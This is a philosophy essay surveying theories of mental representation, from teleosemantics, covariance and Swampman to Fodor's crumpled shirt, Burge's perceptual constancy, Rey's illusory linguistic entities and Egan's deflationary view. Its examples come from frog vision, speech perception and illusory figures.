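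Morgan also argues that detectors and models are the same kind of thing. The length of a shadow varies with the height of the sun, so the shadow is both a detector of the sun's height and a very simple model of it. The internal clocks of animals also fit both descriptions. Daylight keeps them synchronized with the 24-hour day, and they help the animal act at the right time. A Somali cavefish that evolved for millions of years in darkness has a 47-hour rhythm that no longer tracks anything outside the fish, so it represents nothing. If Morgan is right, Ramsey cannot accept the toy car's groove as a representation and reject the frog's cells. But plants have daily clocks too, so Morgan concludes that representation in this sense is not distinctively mental.

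Akagi (2018), in *Representation Re-construed*, accepts that it would be absurd to say that a firing pin represents the trigger, and observes that cognitive scientists do not say such things. According to Akagi, this is because they look for representations only in things they see as organisms, with goals, behaviour that serves the goals, and mechanisms that produce the behaviour. A frog fits this description easily, a gun does not, and Herbert, a robot that wandered around a laboratory at MIT collecting drink cans, falls in between. Goals also help to determine the content, since a fly matters to a frog's goals and a pellet does not. This account plausibly describes how scientists talk but, as Akagi admits, does not establish whether they are right to see a given system as having goals.

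Ward (2026) proposes a test for *directive* states, whose content is an outcome to bring about rather than a fact. Such a state is a representation only if it can help bring about the outcome through different sorts of behaviour. If a state always produces the same movement, we can explain everything by saying that it causes that movement. One could apply a similar test to states that are about facts. A firing pin has a single effect, but a frog that detects a fly may turn, leap or snap, depending on where the fly is.

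### Explaining success and failure

Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* also starts from outcomes that a system can reach in more than one way. The account has three parts. First, the system must have what Shea calls a *task function*, an outcome that it produces robustly, from different starting points and in varied conditions, and that some process has stabilised. An outcome can be stabilised by natural selection, by learning from feedback (which may include the training of an artificial network), by helping the system itself to survive, or by a designer who built the system to produce it.

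Second, states inside the system must be related to the world in ways the system can use. Some of these relations are correlations, like the one between the frog's cells and flies. Others are structural correspondences, as when connections among cells in a rat's brain mirror the layout of places around it. Third, the system must reach its outcomes by processing these states in ways that depend on the relations. A state's content is then whatever it must be related to in order to explain how the system reaches the outcome.

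Shea adds that the explanation must not depend on another relation. The link between the frog's cells and small dark things explains how frogs get fed, but only because small dark things are often flies. The link between the cells and flies, or edible flying things, explains it more directly. Shea's account is therefore closer to Millikan's answer than to Neander's, although it may not settle whether the content is "fly" or "food".

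Experiments by Roger Sperry in the 1940s help show what such an explanation adds to a list of inner causes. Sperry turned frogs' eyes upside down in their sockets. When a fly appeared above, the frog struck downwards, and it did not learn to correct its aim. In some experiments he also cut the optic nerve, and the fibres grew back to their old places in the brain. Lettvin and colleagues confirmed this regrowth by recording from frogs whose optic nerves they had cut about three months before. The fibres' endings again formed an orderly map of the retina, with the four kinds of fibre in their usual layers.

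We could list every inner cause of one of these misdirected strikes, from the first nerve impulse to the last muscle, and find no difference from a successful strike in a normal frog. The list would explain why the tongue went down, but not why going down was a failure or why the frog missed in such a regular way. To explain those facts, we have to mention how places in the brain's map normally correspond to places in the world, and that the frog's aim relies on this correspondence. Cells that fire in a normal frog when a fly is below fire in these frogs when a fly is above. If their content is still "fly below", we can predict the direction of every miss.

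Ramsey could say that we have already explained the misses by the reversed correspondence and need not call it content. Shea would reply that this is what content consists in. To say that the firing means "fly below" is to say that it bears a relation to flies below that the frog exploits to feed. This seems to me the best available answer to the job description challenge, because it gives the word "content" a definite use in explaining success and failure. The word is less useful where the processing is simple, as Dretske conceded about the friend's knock.

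Shea's account excludes most of the ordinary causes and effects that would count as representation if covariance were enough. A firing pin moves in one way in response to one thing, so firing the gun is hardly a robust outcome. Some simple living systems may still qualify as representing. Natural selection has stabilised a bacterium's tendency to make an enzyme when a certain sugar is present, and this tendency helps the bacterium in changing surroundings. Shea might therefore have to accept that the protein that detects the sugar also represents it.

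### Usher's objections

Usher thinks teleosemantics is "much overrated" and that its supporters keep it mainly because it seems to be the only way to supply a norm for correctness. The objections in Usher's 2004 paper apply to what Neander calls "High Church" theories, such as Millikan's, but not to "Low Church" theories, which aim only to explain simple innate contents such as textures or directions of motion.

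Usher's most serious objection is that natural selection does not explain learned concepts: it may have given frogs cells for catching flies, but it did not give anyone cells for recognising basketballs. Dretske and Shea can reply that learning also creates functions, as it did in the rat. Ryder's theory, which Usher was discussing, appeals to both evolution and learning. In Ryder's model, cells in the cortex learn to respond to whatever explains why certain properties go together, such as a kind of animal. Evolution gave the whole network the function of making predictions, and learning determines what each cell predicts.

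Usher objects that the evolutionary part then does not help explain what a cell represents. A cell that came to respond to one kind could have come to respond to another if its random initial connections had been different, and it would have helped with prediction just as well. The function of predicting therefore cannot explain why the cell represents the first kind rather than the second. Millikan answers this sort of argument with the example of a chameleon, whose skin has the general function of matching whatever the animal sits on. When the chameleon sits on a particular brown branch, its skin acquires the more specific function of matching that brown, even if no chameleon ever sat on that shade before. A general function and a particular history together yield a specific function, which the skin fails to perform if it turns green.

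The second objection, which Usher takes from Fodor, concerns properties that occur together. If nearly all the small dark moving things around ancestral frogs were flies, then frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were also snapping at flies. History alone does not seem to determine which kind of snapping selection favoured. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait because of the property that causes the benefit. Sober illustrates this with a toy that sorts balls by letting the small ones drop through holes. All the small balls happen to be green, so the toy selects green balls, but it does not select them for being green. Likewise, frogs survived because the things they ate were flies, not because those things were dark.

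Usher replies that being a fly isn't what kept frogs alive either. Flies kept frogs alive because they are nutritious, so by this reasoning frogs do not represent flies. This is a good objection to the view that frogs represent flies, but Millikan accepts that they represent food. It also doesn't refute Neander's view, since size, darkness and movement did causally affect the frog's eye.

The third objection is about *Swampman*, a character Donald Davidson invented in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact duplicate of a living person. The duplicate walks home, greets the family and asks for water. It has no evolutionary history and has learned nothing, so on a historical theory its states have no functions and are not about anything. Millikan and Neander accept this conclusion. Usher finds it incredible, and says that if the duplicate can recognise water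 as well as we can, it means by "water" what we mean.

Usher also doubts that history matters so much to the thoughts of people with ordinary pasts. For all anyone knows, water in Europe and America might differ in some elementary particle that doesn't affect how it behaves. On a historical theory, Europeans and Americans would then share no thoughts about water, even though no test of the water could reveal the difference.

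Artiga (2012) describes a proposal by the philosopher Jesse Prinz that would give Swampman thoughts without going back to actual covariance. On this proposal, a concept's content depends partly on what would cause it in nearby possible worlds where the person has the concept. Swampman has never met a dog, but dogs would set off its dog state. However, convincing mimics would also set off the state in nearby worlds, and the theory gives up the feature that made functions attractive, which was that they could appeal to the past to say that the state is not about mimics.

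Defenders of the historical view usually reply that Swampman is too strange an example to refute a theory of actual animals. They add that its heart is in the same position as its thoughts. The heart pumps, but it isn't there because earlier hearts pumped, so on their view it has no function and can't malfunction. This reply is consistent, but it will not persuade someone who is more confident that Swampman has thoughts than that functions depend on history.

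Shea's account makes the conclusion easier to accept, because it implies that Swampman lacks thoughts only for a short while. At first, the duplicate has not succeeded or failed at anything, and none of its outcomes has been stabilised, so there is no pattern of success for content to explain. But once it drinks, learns from mistakes and stays alive because of what it does, it begins to acquire task functions, and its states acquire content with them. Usher would presumably answer that the duplicate's ability to recognise water need not change during that time.

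## The crumpled shirt: responses to properties that no law connects to the senses

Anyone who denies that a bacterium's protein represents sugar needs a principled line between things that have representations and things that don't. Jerry Fodor, who explains behaviour by inner representations, faced this demand in the 1980s. Silvers (1989), in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*, describes the objection that without such a line there would be no good reason to deny representations even to paper clips. In "Why Paramecia Don't Have Mental Representations" (1986), Fodor bases the line on the kinds of property a creature can respond to.

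A paramecium is a single-celled organism that, in Fodor's example, swims away from bright light. Light intensity figures in laws, so a law can connect it directly to the swimming. People can also respond to a shirt's being crumpled, a property Fodor calls *nonnomic*, meaning that nothing falls under a law because it is a crumpled shirt. *Semantic properties and the computational model of mind* (Campbell, 1990) gives Fodor's other examples, such as being a left shoe or being a certain distance from the Eiffel Tower. Left shoes obey many laws, but because of their weight or chemical composition. Crumpled shirts come in many fabrics, colours and shapes, so it would be surprising if they all affected the eye in one distinctive way.

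Fodor explains how people respond to them anyway:

1. The shirt has some properties that do figure in laws about the senses, such as how it reflects light.
2. By these laws, the shirt causes states in the person that carry information about those properties.
3. The states serve as premises for an inference, which concludes that the thing is a crumpled shirt.
4. This conclusion, together with the person's other states, leads to behaviour such as fetching an iron.

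There is no law that people who see crumpled shirts iron them, but there may be a law, with exceptions, that people iron a shirt if they think they see that it is crumpled and want to look tidy. Fodor calls responding to nonnomic properties, such as being a crumpled shirt, "the great evolutionary problem that mental representation was invented to solve". By the resulting test, a creature has mental representations if and only if it can respond selectively to such properties, which paramecia and thermostats cannot do.

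### Where direct covariance gives out

On Usher's theory, a state represents whatever most reliably causes it. On Fodor's test, if a law connects a property directly to a response, we can explain the response without mentioning representation. A response involves representation only when no such law exists. RNA copies and firing pins therefore represent nothing, however well they match their causes. The frog's convexity detectors probably fail the test too, since size, darkness and movement all appear in laws.

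This is awkward for the theory of content Fodor published a year later. On that theory, a state means "dog" partly because there is a law that dogs cause that state. To explain thoughts about shirts the same way, Fodor needs a law that shirts cause them. But such a law would make being a shirt a nomic property, and by the 1986 test a response to shirts would no longer require representation.

A passage that Cummins quotes in *Covariance II* suggests a way out. People can't see protons, so they keep track of them largely by inference. Fodor says that a reliable correlation between protons and thoughts about protons is enough for those thoughts to be about protons, whatever mechanism produces the correlation. One could then say that shirts have no direct lawful connection to thoughts about them, only an indirect one that inference makes possible. Inference would explain how people keep track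 of shirts, and the resulting correlation would explain why their thoughts are about shirts. The 1986 definition, as Campbell reports it, doesn't distinguish direct laws from indirect ones, but Fodor could add the distinction.

Cummins thinks the explanation would still be circular. Thoughts about cats covary with cats because people draw inferences from what they know about cats, and this knowledge consists of representations. A theory that explains representation by covariance then relies on representation to explain the covariance. Fodor can refer to "the mechanism that does the trick" without using words like "means". But Cummins compares this to defining caloric, the heat fluid of an abandoned theory, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, which identifies caloric without explaining what it is.

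Fodor could reply that inferences about shirts may start from simpler states, such as states about light and edges, whose content does not depend on any inference. These states would have to get their content from direct laws. Yet a paramecium also has a state that covaries with light by a direct law, and Fodor denies that the state represents anything. The difference seems to be that a person's state serves as a premise and the paramecium's does not. If so, the person's state is a representation because of how the person uses it, not because it covaries with light.

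### Pylyshyn's accident

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave a related argument in 1984. Someone who sees a car accident will probably try to get help. But according to Pylyshyn, virtually no physical property of a scene, however complicated, is both necessary and sufficient for someone to see it as an accident. Very different scenes can look like accidents, and people can interpret the same scene differently. In one of Campbell's examples, a devout Catholic at communion believes the bread is flesh, while most non-Catholics would swear it is bread. We can often predict what a person will do if we know how they interpret a scene, but we may not be able to from a physical description of the scene alone.

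Pylyshyn gave other examples of properties that people respond to but physics does not describe, such as being beautiful, being a chair and being a sentence of English. He held that responding to them usually involves inferring the best hypothesis about what is out there. But some early stage of perception must respond to the world regardless of what the perceiver believes. Otherwise people would perceive only what they already believed or wanted to be true.

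Showing that behaviour can vary while the stimulus stays the same is not enough for this argument. Campbell points out that a cheap chess computer may respond differently to the same move on level 1 and level 2. Its internal state has changed, but we don't need to say that it believes it should play better. Pylyshyn's argument is better because it also explains that physically different scenes lead to the same kind of behaviour because the person takes all of them to be accidents.

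### Explaining the ironing without the shirt

Campbell objects that Fodor's own account shows how to do without nonnomic properties. Suppose Fred irons a crumpled shirt. Light from the shirt affects Fred's eyes by law, and the resulting states cause Fred's conclusion, presumably by further laws. We can explain every step without mentioning that the object is a crumpled shirt. Fodor expected this kind of objection and called it "loopy" to deny that people see shirts. Campbell accepts that light from shirts reaches people's eyes, but thinks that if "seeing shirts" means recognising them as shirts, Fodor has assumed what his argument was supposed to prove.

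A better reply is that Fred irons many crumpled shirts, and the light they reflect may have nothing in common that explains all the ironing. Campbell answers with a dilemma. If Fred irons them *because* they are crumpled shirts, then a law connects crumpled shirts with ironing, and being a crumpled shirt is nomic after all. If no law connects the two, being a crumpled shirt does not help to explain the ironing.

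This seems too strict, because it assumes that every explanation needs a law about the property it cites. On Woodward's account, it is enough that changing the property would change the outcome. If someone had smoothed out the shirt, Fred would not have ironed it. So the creases help to explain the ironing, even if there is no general law about crumpled shirts. But this defence weakens Fodor's contrast with the paramecium. Creases and light intensity can both affect behaviour, and they differ in that creases do so through a much greater variety of physical stimuli.

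Campbell also considers a detector that finds most crumpled shirts. Engineers could surely build one. Fodor could say that the detector responds only to typical features of shirts, since it fails when those features are missing. But people also miss some shirts and mistake other things for shirts, so the same reasoning would imply that people do not respond to crumpled shirts either.

Suppose Fred sees a car run off the road and calls an ambulance, but the crash was a Hollywood stunt. He calls because he thinks it was an accident, just as he would after a real one. Campbell concludes that we can explain the call without the fact that something is an accident. For Fodor, this fact "enters into the story twice", once in the world and once as Fred represents it, and Fred's belief is true only if the crash really was an accident. The fact therefore still helps explain why some calls bring help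 to injured people and others bring an ambulance to a film set.

### Whether the test is circular

To use Fodor's test, we have to know whether a creature is responding to a nonnomic property or to lawful properties that usually accompany it. A paramecium swims away from sunlight. Being the sun is presumably nonnomic, since a different star with the same mass and radiation would affect the planets in the same way. Campbell asks why we should not say that the paramecium recognises the sun and sometimes mistakes a lamp for it.

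Fodor admits that there is no strict criterion, but suggests three signs that a creature is responding to something's being a crumpled shirt:

- It says that the thing is a crumpled shirt.
- Its behaviour correlates better with crumpled shirts than with any particular set of their lawful properties.
- Other creatures in the same circumstances do not behave in the same way, perhaps because they have different information.

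None of these signs supports the claim that paramecia recognise the sun. Paramecia say nothing, they respond to the brightness of the light whatever its source, and in the example they all behave alike. Campbell replies that the signs could mislead us, and that we could check them only if we already knew which states were representations. This objection is fair for what a creature says, because a statement about shirts is already a representation. It is less fair for the second sign, because an experimenter could find out, without assuming anything about representation, that a lamp drives paramecia away just as well as the sun does.

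The second sign has another problem. If Fred calls an ambulance after accidents and after convincing stunts, the calls correlate better with "accident or stunt" than with "accident". Campbell notes that there are infinitely many such rival properties. Choosing "accident" over them requires solving the disjunction problem. Fodor's answer to the status question therefore depends on an answer to the content question, which Fodor later tried to supply through asymmetric dependence.

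### Burge and the square table

Tyler Burge's 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* sets a less demanding standard for representation than Fodor does. Burge thinks that many animals represent their surroundings in perception, without language or reasoning. He counts a perceptual state as a representation if it can be accurate or inaccurate, and he denies that carrying information is enough for this.

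Adams and Maher illustrate the reason in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* with a fossil thigh bone of a Megalosaurus. Like the tree stump, the fossil carries information about the past but cannot misrepresent it.

Giving a state the function of carrying information makes failure possible, but Burge thinks that failing to perform a function is different from being inaccurate. Biological functions concern what is useful, and a fast, inaccurate system can be more useful than a slow, accurate one. An alarm system that is working properly can still produce false alarms, like those in the rustling grass. Burge accepts that perceptual states have functions, but thinks that their functions alone don't make them accurate or inaccurate.

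For Burge, the extra ingredient is *perceptual constancy*. When someone walks around a square table, its image on the retina keeps changing shape, but the table still looks square. Each image could have come from a table of some other shape, so the image alone does not determine the table's shape. Burge calls this the *underdetermination problem*. The visual system solves it through processes that favour the most likely causes in its normal surroundings. Burge calls the laws of these processes *formation principles*, and stresses that the animal does not know them or reason from them.

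Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, describe an example from research on how people see shades of grey. The light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both the surface and the lighting:

luminance = reflectance × illumination

White paper that reflects 90 percent of the light falling on it reflects 9 units when lit by 10, and dark card that reflects 9 percent reflects the same amount when lit by 100. The psychologist Alan Gilchrist and colleagues proposed that the visual system treats the surface with the highest luminance in a scene as white and estimates the lightness of the others relative to it. This rule is often right, but if the lightest thing in view is grey, the rule makes it look white. On Burge's account, such a misperception occurs when a constancy mechanism operates in abnormal conditions and responds as if the cause were the usual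 one.

Frogs have constancy too. Adams and Maher quote the philosopher Peter Schulte's summary of research from 1968 and 1977, which found that frogs respond to an object's real size rather than the size of its image. They usually ignore a large, distant object that casts a small image, but respond to a small object close enough to cast a large image. So frogs may pass Burge's test for representing the size of their prey, even if they fail Fodor's.

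### Whether constancy is only a more complex covariance

Suppose a frog sees objects 1 cm and 2 cm wide, each either 20 cm or 40 cm away, and all four combinations are equally common. The near 1 cm object and the far 2 cm object both cast images about 2.9 degrees wide. Cell A fires whenever the image is less than 3 degrees wide. Cell B also receives a perfectly reliable cue to distance and fires only for 1 cm objects.

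| | Information about the width of the image | Information about the width of the object |
|---|---|---|
| Cell A | 0.81 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Cell B | 0.50 bits | 1.00 bit |

Without constancy, the cell covaries better with the image than with the object. Constancy reverses this, which is progress on the distality problem because the width of the image no longer screens off the object from the cell. But constancy is still a kind of covariance, and the combination of image and distance cue also gives 1 bit of information about Cell B. If the cue is sometimes wrong, the cell will covary better with this combination than with the object. The statistics therefore do not show that the cell is about the object rather than the combined input. Burge could answer that the mechanism functions to track objects, but this goes beyond covariance.

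Adams and Maher argue that constancy does not mark the start of representation. Shivering has the function of indicating a drop in core body temperature, and it can occur when there has been no drop. Burge would not count it as a representation. Yet its main difference from a constancy mechanism seems to be that it indicates something inside the body, while the mechanism indicates something farther away. Burge says that constancy separates appearance from reality, but Adams and Maher answer that a retinal image is as real as a table. They also doubt that variation in the image is what matters, since a sphere casts a round image from every direction and people still perceive it as a sphere. The sphere is a weak example, because the mechanism that handles it would also handle a cube, whose image does vary. The argument about distance is stronger. Constancy gives us a reason to say that a state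 is about the table and not the image, but that helps more with what the state represents than with whether it is a representation at all.

Adams and Maher would require a system to be able to change its own behaviour when it is inaccurate. A person who should be quiet can stop talking, for example, whereas a window that should be shut can't close itself. The two think constancy mechanisms alone are like the window, although these mechanisms might still represent as parts of larger systems. The requirement resembles Wu's, and it would probably exclude Sperry's frogs, which never learned to correct their aim.

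Ganson and colleagues question whether constancy and underdetermination even go together. Seeing distance by *convergence*, the turning of the eyes towards a point, is one of Burge's own examples of perception. For a point straight ahead, the distance is

d = (a/2) / tan(γ/2)

where a is the distance between the eyes and γ is the angle between their lines of sight. If the eyes are 6 cm apart and the angle is about 6.9 degrees, the point is 50 cm away. The visual system needs no assumption about what is likely, because the angle settles the answer. Burge replies that there might be no object at that point, but Ganson and colleagues point out that the distance to the point would be the same. Similarly, a fruit fly that turns to follow a moving scene must distinguish the scene's movement from its own. It can do so by using signals about its own movements, without having to guess.

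If Burge counted any stable response as constancy, the notion would cover too much. A drinker can keep detecting juniper in slightly diluted gin, and a burning pain can feel the same when its cause becomes slightly stronger. Burge does not regard human smell as perception in the relevant sense, because we can explain it without mentioning accuracy.

Ganson and colleagues' last objection relies on Dretske's view that content explains an individual's behaviour only if the individual learned that behaviour. *E. coli* bacteria swim towards suitable temperatures, and they would respond to their sensory states in the same way even if a change in their surroundings altered what those states indicated. An instinctive response that depends on a constancy mechanism may be just as inflexible. Burge could borrow Shea's reply that content explains why a fixed response succeeds or fails, but that reply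 might also apply to the bacteria, which Burge wants to exclude.

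## Words and illusory triangles: representing what does not exist

People seem to represent things that do not exist, as well as things that do, such as Fred's crumpled shirt and the table that looks square from every side. In a figure by the psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa, three black discs on white paper each have a wedge missing, and the gaps form the corners of a triangle. Most people see a bright white triangle covering part of each disc. They see its edges running across the blank paper between the discs, although nobody drew those edges and a light meter would not detect them.

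In Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview With Georges Rey*, the philosopher says that when someone sees an illusory triangle, there is no triangle on the paper or in the viewer's brain, only a representation of one. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano struggled with the general puzzle of how people can think about things that do not exist. They can think about ghosts, for example, but cannot kick one. The puzzle is especially hard for causal theories, since something that does not exist cannot cause a state in the brain. Rey believes that words, like the triangle, are represented but do not exist.

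### What the sound wave contains

People hear speech as separate words made of separate consonants and vowels, but the sound wave does not divide up that way. One of Dupre's examples in *Correspondence and Construction* is the consonants /b/ and /p/, which differ in how soon the vocal cords start to vibrate after the lips release the air. The delay can take any value, but English speakers tend to hear /b/ up to about 30 milliseconds and /p/ beyond that. A consonant with a delay of 28 milliseconds therefore sounds more like one with a delay of 15 than one with a delay of 32.

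When someone says "He could pass the salt", their lips are already closing for the /p/ as they finish "could", so the word usually ends in a /b/, but listeners still hear a /d/. The same recording of "Mitsubishi" sounds like Mit-su-bi-shi to English speakers and Mi-tsu-bi-shi to Japanese speakers, because Japanese syllables can begin with "ts" and English ones generally can't.

What a person hears can change even if the sound stays the same. In *Lexical Influences on Auditory Streaming*, listeners heard a syllable, such as "stem", repeated for 150 seconds. After a few seconds, the "s" seemed to split off. From then on, they sometimes heard "stem" and sometimes a separate hiss and "dem".

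Activity in part of the temporal lobe does covary with the boundaries between words, but only in listeners who know the language. *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe* reports recordings from people listening to their own language and to an unfamiliar one. This area responded to the vowels and consonants of both languages in similar ways, but it showed enhanced encoding of word boundaries only for the native language. In bilingual people, this enhancement occurred for both of their languages.

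Many linguists think that sentences contain parts with no sound. In "The men wanted to leave by themselves", the men are the ones who would leave, but "to leave" has no pronounced subject. These linguists posit a silent one, called PRO. Collins (2026), in *Use/Mention and Another Hot Mess*, uses PRO to explain why "The man wanted to leave by themselves" is unacceptable. "Themselves" needs a plural antecedent in its own clause, and the only candidate is PRO, which here stands for one man. Linguists disagree about PRO, but Collins points out that rival theories also posit items with no sound.

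### Rey's shared illusion

The linguist Noam Chomsky treats linguistics as a branch of psychology that studies the system in a speaker's mind that determines which sentences are possible. Rey defends most of this programme in the 2020 book *Representation of Language*, but adds that the system works with states that have content, such as that a certain sound is a noun. Rey also claims that this content is almost always false, because sounds are not really nouns and contain no phrases or syllables.

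Rey's *In Defense of Folieism* compares communication to a *folie à deux*, a delusion that two people share. On this view, which Rey calls *folieism*, speakers and hearers have a stable, harmless illusion that they are producing and hearing words.

Rey's main reason for positing content resembles Fodor's argument about the shirt. Rey argues that no physical property makes a sound a noun, so people can respond to nouns only by representing sounds as nouns. Rey also argues that people can hear, read and say the same word, even though the signals and brain processes involved are very different. He thinks their content must be what they share.

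Dupre objects that false representations cannot explain success in the usual way. Someone picks up a cup without spilling it because they represented its distance correctly, but Rey cannot say that a conversation succeeds because people represented the words correctly. Before arguing against the illusion in *Testimony and Illusion*, Barber (2006) describes a possible answer, which is that if speaker and hearer are deluded in exactly the same way, their mistakes cancel out. This seems to explain why conversations succeed, but it relies on a match between two people's states, and one might be able to describe that match without saying what either state is about.

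The philosopher Michael Devitt denies that there is an illusion. He holds that sounds really are nouns and verbs because of a community's conventions. Rey (2006) replies in *Conventions, Intuitions and Linguistic Inexistents* that even if such things existed, neither communication nor linguistic theory would need them.

### What the states could covary with

Usher's theory handles the Kanizsa figure well. Suppose a state T occurs 95 percent of the time when a person looks at a real triangle and 90 percent of the time when the person looks at Kanizsa's figure. By condition 1, T represents triangles and misrepresents the figure. This holds even for a psychologist who sees a thousand such figures for every real triangle. T can therefore represent a triangle where there is none, as long as triangles exist elsewhere.

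The result depends on which triangles we count. A white paper triangle over three whole discs on white paper could send the same light to the eye as Kanizsa's figure. If we compared the figure only with such triangles, the two would tie, as the bees and hoverflies did.

Rey has a harder example. Euclidean triangles have perfectly straight sides with no thickness, and nothing in the world is like that. If we calculate the forward probability from actual cases, we get

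P(T|perfect triangle) = P(T and perfect triangle) / P(perfect triangle) = 0/0

which has no value. A covariance theorist could appeal to laws instead and say that a perfect triangle would set off T if there were one. But a triangle with very slightly bent sides would set off T just as reliably, so "perfect triangle" would not rank first. It seems better to say that T represents roughly triangular shapes, which do exist, and that people learn to think about perfect ones through geometry.

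For speech, the theorist could say that hearing a /d/ represents a range of sounds. The range would have to include the /b/ in "could pass" and would differ between languages. These sounds may have nothing in common except that speakers of the language hear them as /d/. Hearing a /d/ would covary very well with that property, and one person could still mishear a sound that others hear correctly. But the theory was supposed to explain what listeners' states are about by what those states covary with, and here we can identify the sounds only by how listeners classify them.

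A better candidate is the speaker's intention. The last consonant of "could" varies, but the speaker means to say the same word each time, and the hearer usually recovers it. Rey agrees that hearers work out what the speaker intended to utter. But that intention is an intention to say "could", so we now need to know what it is about. If it is about a word, and words do not exist, we still have to explain how a state can represent something that does not exist.

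Rey's own theory of content is a variation on Fodor's asymmetric dependence. Dupre's review of *Representation of Language* explains it with the name "Napoleon", which people sometimes use for any short, aggressive person. They use it that way because it is Napoleon Bonaparte's name, but that use does not explain why it is his name. The use that explains the other fixes the meaning. Similarly, a state could represent perfect cubes if its responses to imperfect cubes depend on how it would respond to a perfect one, and not the other way round.

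Dupre finds this plausible for cubes but not for grammar. We can imagine a world with perfect cubes, but it is much harder to imagine what would have to be in the air for someone to perceive correctly that "The man wanted to leave by themselves" breaks a rule about reflexive pronouns. We also have little reason to think that people would recognise a real silent subject if they met one, since their perceptual systems developed in response to ordinary sounds.

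Rey also allows some content to come from a state's role among other states. The usual example is the word "and", whose meaning seems to consist in the inferences it permits, such as from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet". Perhaps a state represents a noun because of how the grammar combines it with other states. But Dupre thinks that content is then a "third wheel", because the description of how the states combine is already a complete explanation. If Rey is right, explaining a mistake about a sentence is a distinct kind of explanation, which depends on what the speaker's states are about. But it is still unclear what gives the states involved in grammar their content.

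### Representations of nothing

Chomsky avoids the problem by denying that these states are about anything. They take part in thought and action, but he sees "no reason to seek any other relation to the world". He says the same of vision, so on his view there is no fact about whether the frog's cells represent a fly or a moving dot.

In *What are Linguistic Representations?*, the linguist David Adger (2021) explains how the word "representation" came to have this use. According to Adger, earlier linguists began with recorded speech and sorted it into sounds, then words, then phrases, so their symbols did represent properties of speech. In a work from 1955, Chomsky instead defined each level of structure independently and gave rules for relating the levels. He kept the word "representation", but from then on it meant a structure that the grammar generates. Such a structure isn't about an utterance,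 just as a combination of hydrogen and oxygen atoms isn't about water.

Rey thinks this confuses a thing with its representation, like confusing dogs with the word "dogs". Ghosts and rotating cubes are "in the mind" in the sense that people think about them, but it would be absurd to look for them in the brain. Adger answers that linguists claim PRO and noun phrases are part of what a mind is made of, without claiming that people think about them. Linguists also say that we do not yet know how the brain realises these structures.

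Adger's explanation of why "Which woman did you wonder when left?" sounds wrong shows what this approach can do:

1. The sound activates stored items for "which", "woman" and the other words.
2. Each item has features that determine what it can combine with.
3. The listener's grammar tries to build a structure from the items in that order.
4. The structure would have to link "which woman" to the subject position of "left", and the grammar does not allow a link of that kind across the boundary of the inner clause.

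This explanation makes no reference to what the structure is about, though its first step requires a physical route from sound to structure. Adger cites a 2013 experiment in which the brains of premature babies responded strongly to the subtle difference between [b] and [g] but not to the much larger acoustic difference between male and female voices, while rats showed the opposite pattern. This is good evidence that human brains are built to pick out certain speech sounds. It is less helpful for PRO, which is silent, so Adger has to rely on the grammar to supply it.

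Collins also denies that linguistics needs content, but disagrees with Adger about what is in the brain. In *Representations without Representa*, Collins borrows a device from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A picture of a unicorn cannot stand in a relation to a unicorn, but we can call it a "unicorn-picture" to say what kind of picture it is. We could call a brain state a "noun-representation" in the same way. In the 2026 paper, Collins adds that a linguist's description can be true of a speaker even if nothing in the speaker's brain corresponds to its individual parts. Similarly, "Sherlock Holmes is smarter than Donald Duck" is true because of a collection of stories and films, not because of two individuals.

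Collins can then answer Rey's point that hearing and saying a word must have something in common. The systems for sound, grammar and meaning constrain one another so reliably that they seem to pass the same thing between them, but they need not share a content to do this, just as a lock and key fit each other without sharing one. The reply is promising, but it depends on linguists being able to describe all of these constraints, which they cannot yet do.

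On this view, linguistics explains in the same way as chemistry, by describing a hidden structure and deriving observable results from it, so the status question hardly arises. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, raises the objection from ubiquity that far too many things would then count as representations, since an intelligent system has all sorts of states between input and output. Chomsky could give up the word "representation", but Egan thinks some notion of content is still needed to connect the theory with what it is meant to explain, such as people's ability to understand a sentence.

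### Egan's mathematics and its gloss

Egan illustrates the alternative with a theory of how people reach for things. The brain has to find the difference between the position of the hand and that of the target. Suppose the hand is 10 cm to the right of some reference point and 20 cm ahead of it, and a cup is 40 cm to the right and 60 cm ahead. The calculation is

(40, 60) − (10, 20) = (30, 40)

so the hand must move 30 cm to the right and 40 cm forward. A sailor who knew the positions of the ship and a buried treasure relative to the home port could use the same subtraction to set a course. The mathematical description therefore applies to the mechanism whatever its surroundings and whatever it is for. Egan calls the numbers or vectors that the description assigns to its states their *mathematical content*.

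Egan calls "the cup is there" *cognitive content*. It belongs to the theory's informal *gloss*, which shows how subtracting vectors helps someone pick up a cup. Egan imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, whose states covary with the edges of objects. On another planet, where light behaves differently, an identical mechanism covaries with shadows, which helps its owner see just as well. The two mechanisms compute the same function, but a textbook on Earth would say that Visua represents edges. A publisher who wanted to sell one textbook on both planets could say that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Readers would find this less useful, but Egan thinks it would be just as correct.

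Egan developed the view in a 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan writes that calling a state a representation does not require any special relation between the state and what it is about. The same kind of state could have had another content or none, and people attribute content because doing so serves some purpose. Egan now extends this view to mathematical content, and sees little point in asking whether a group of neurons really represents a particular vector.

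Covariance still matters on Egan's account, but for a different reason than in Usher's theory. A full theory of Visua includes the fact that its states correlate with edges in its normal surroundings. Egan holds that this correlation and the mathematics explain why Visua's owner sees so well, but that neither determines what the states represent. So she thinks that whether the frog's cells mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing" depends on what a biologist is trying to explain.

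This makes nonexistent things much less troubling. The mechanism behind the Kanizsa illusion may be computing exactly the function it always computes. We say it misrepresents because we are interested in whether people see what is in front of them, and here they do not. Egan, in *The Structure of Perceptual Experience*, similarly holds that we classify the experience itself by comparing it with things in the external world. On this view, seeing the illusory triangle means having the sort of experience people normally have in front of a triangle. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, finds this surprisingly compelling but points out that it leaves open what that sort of experience is, and that it might turn out to be a state that represents a triangle.

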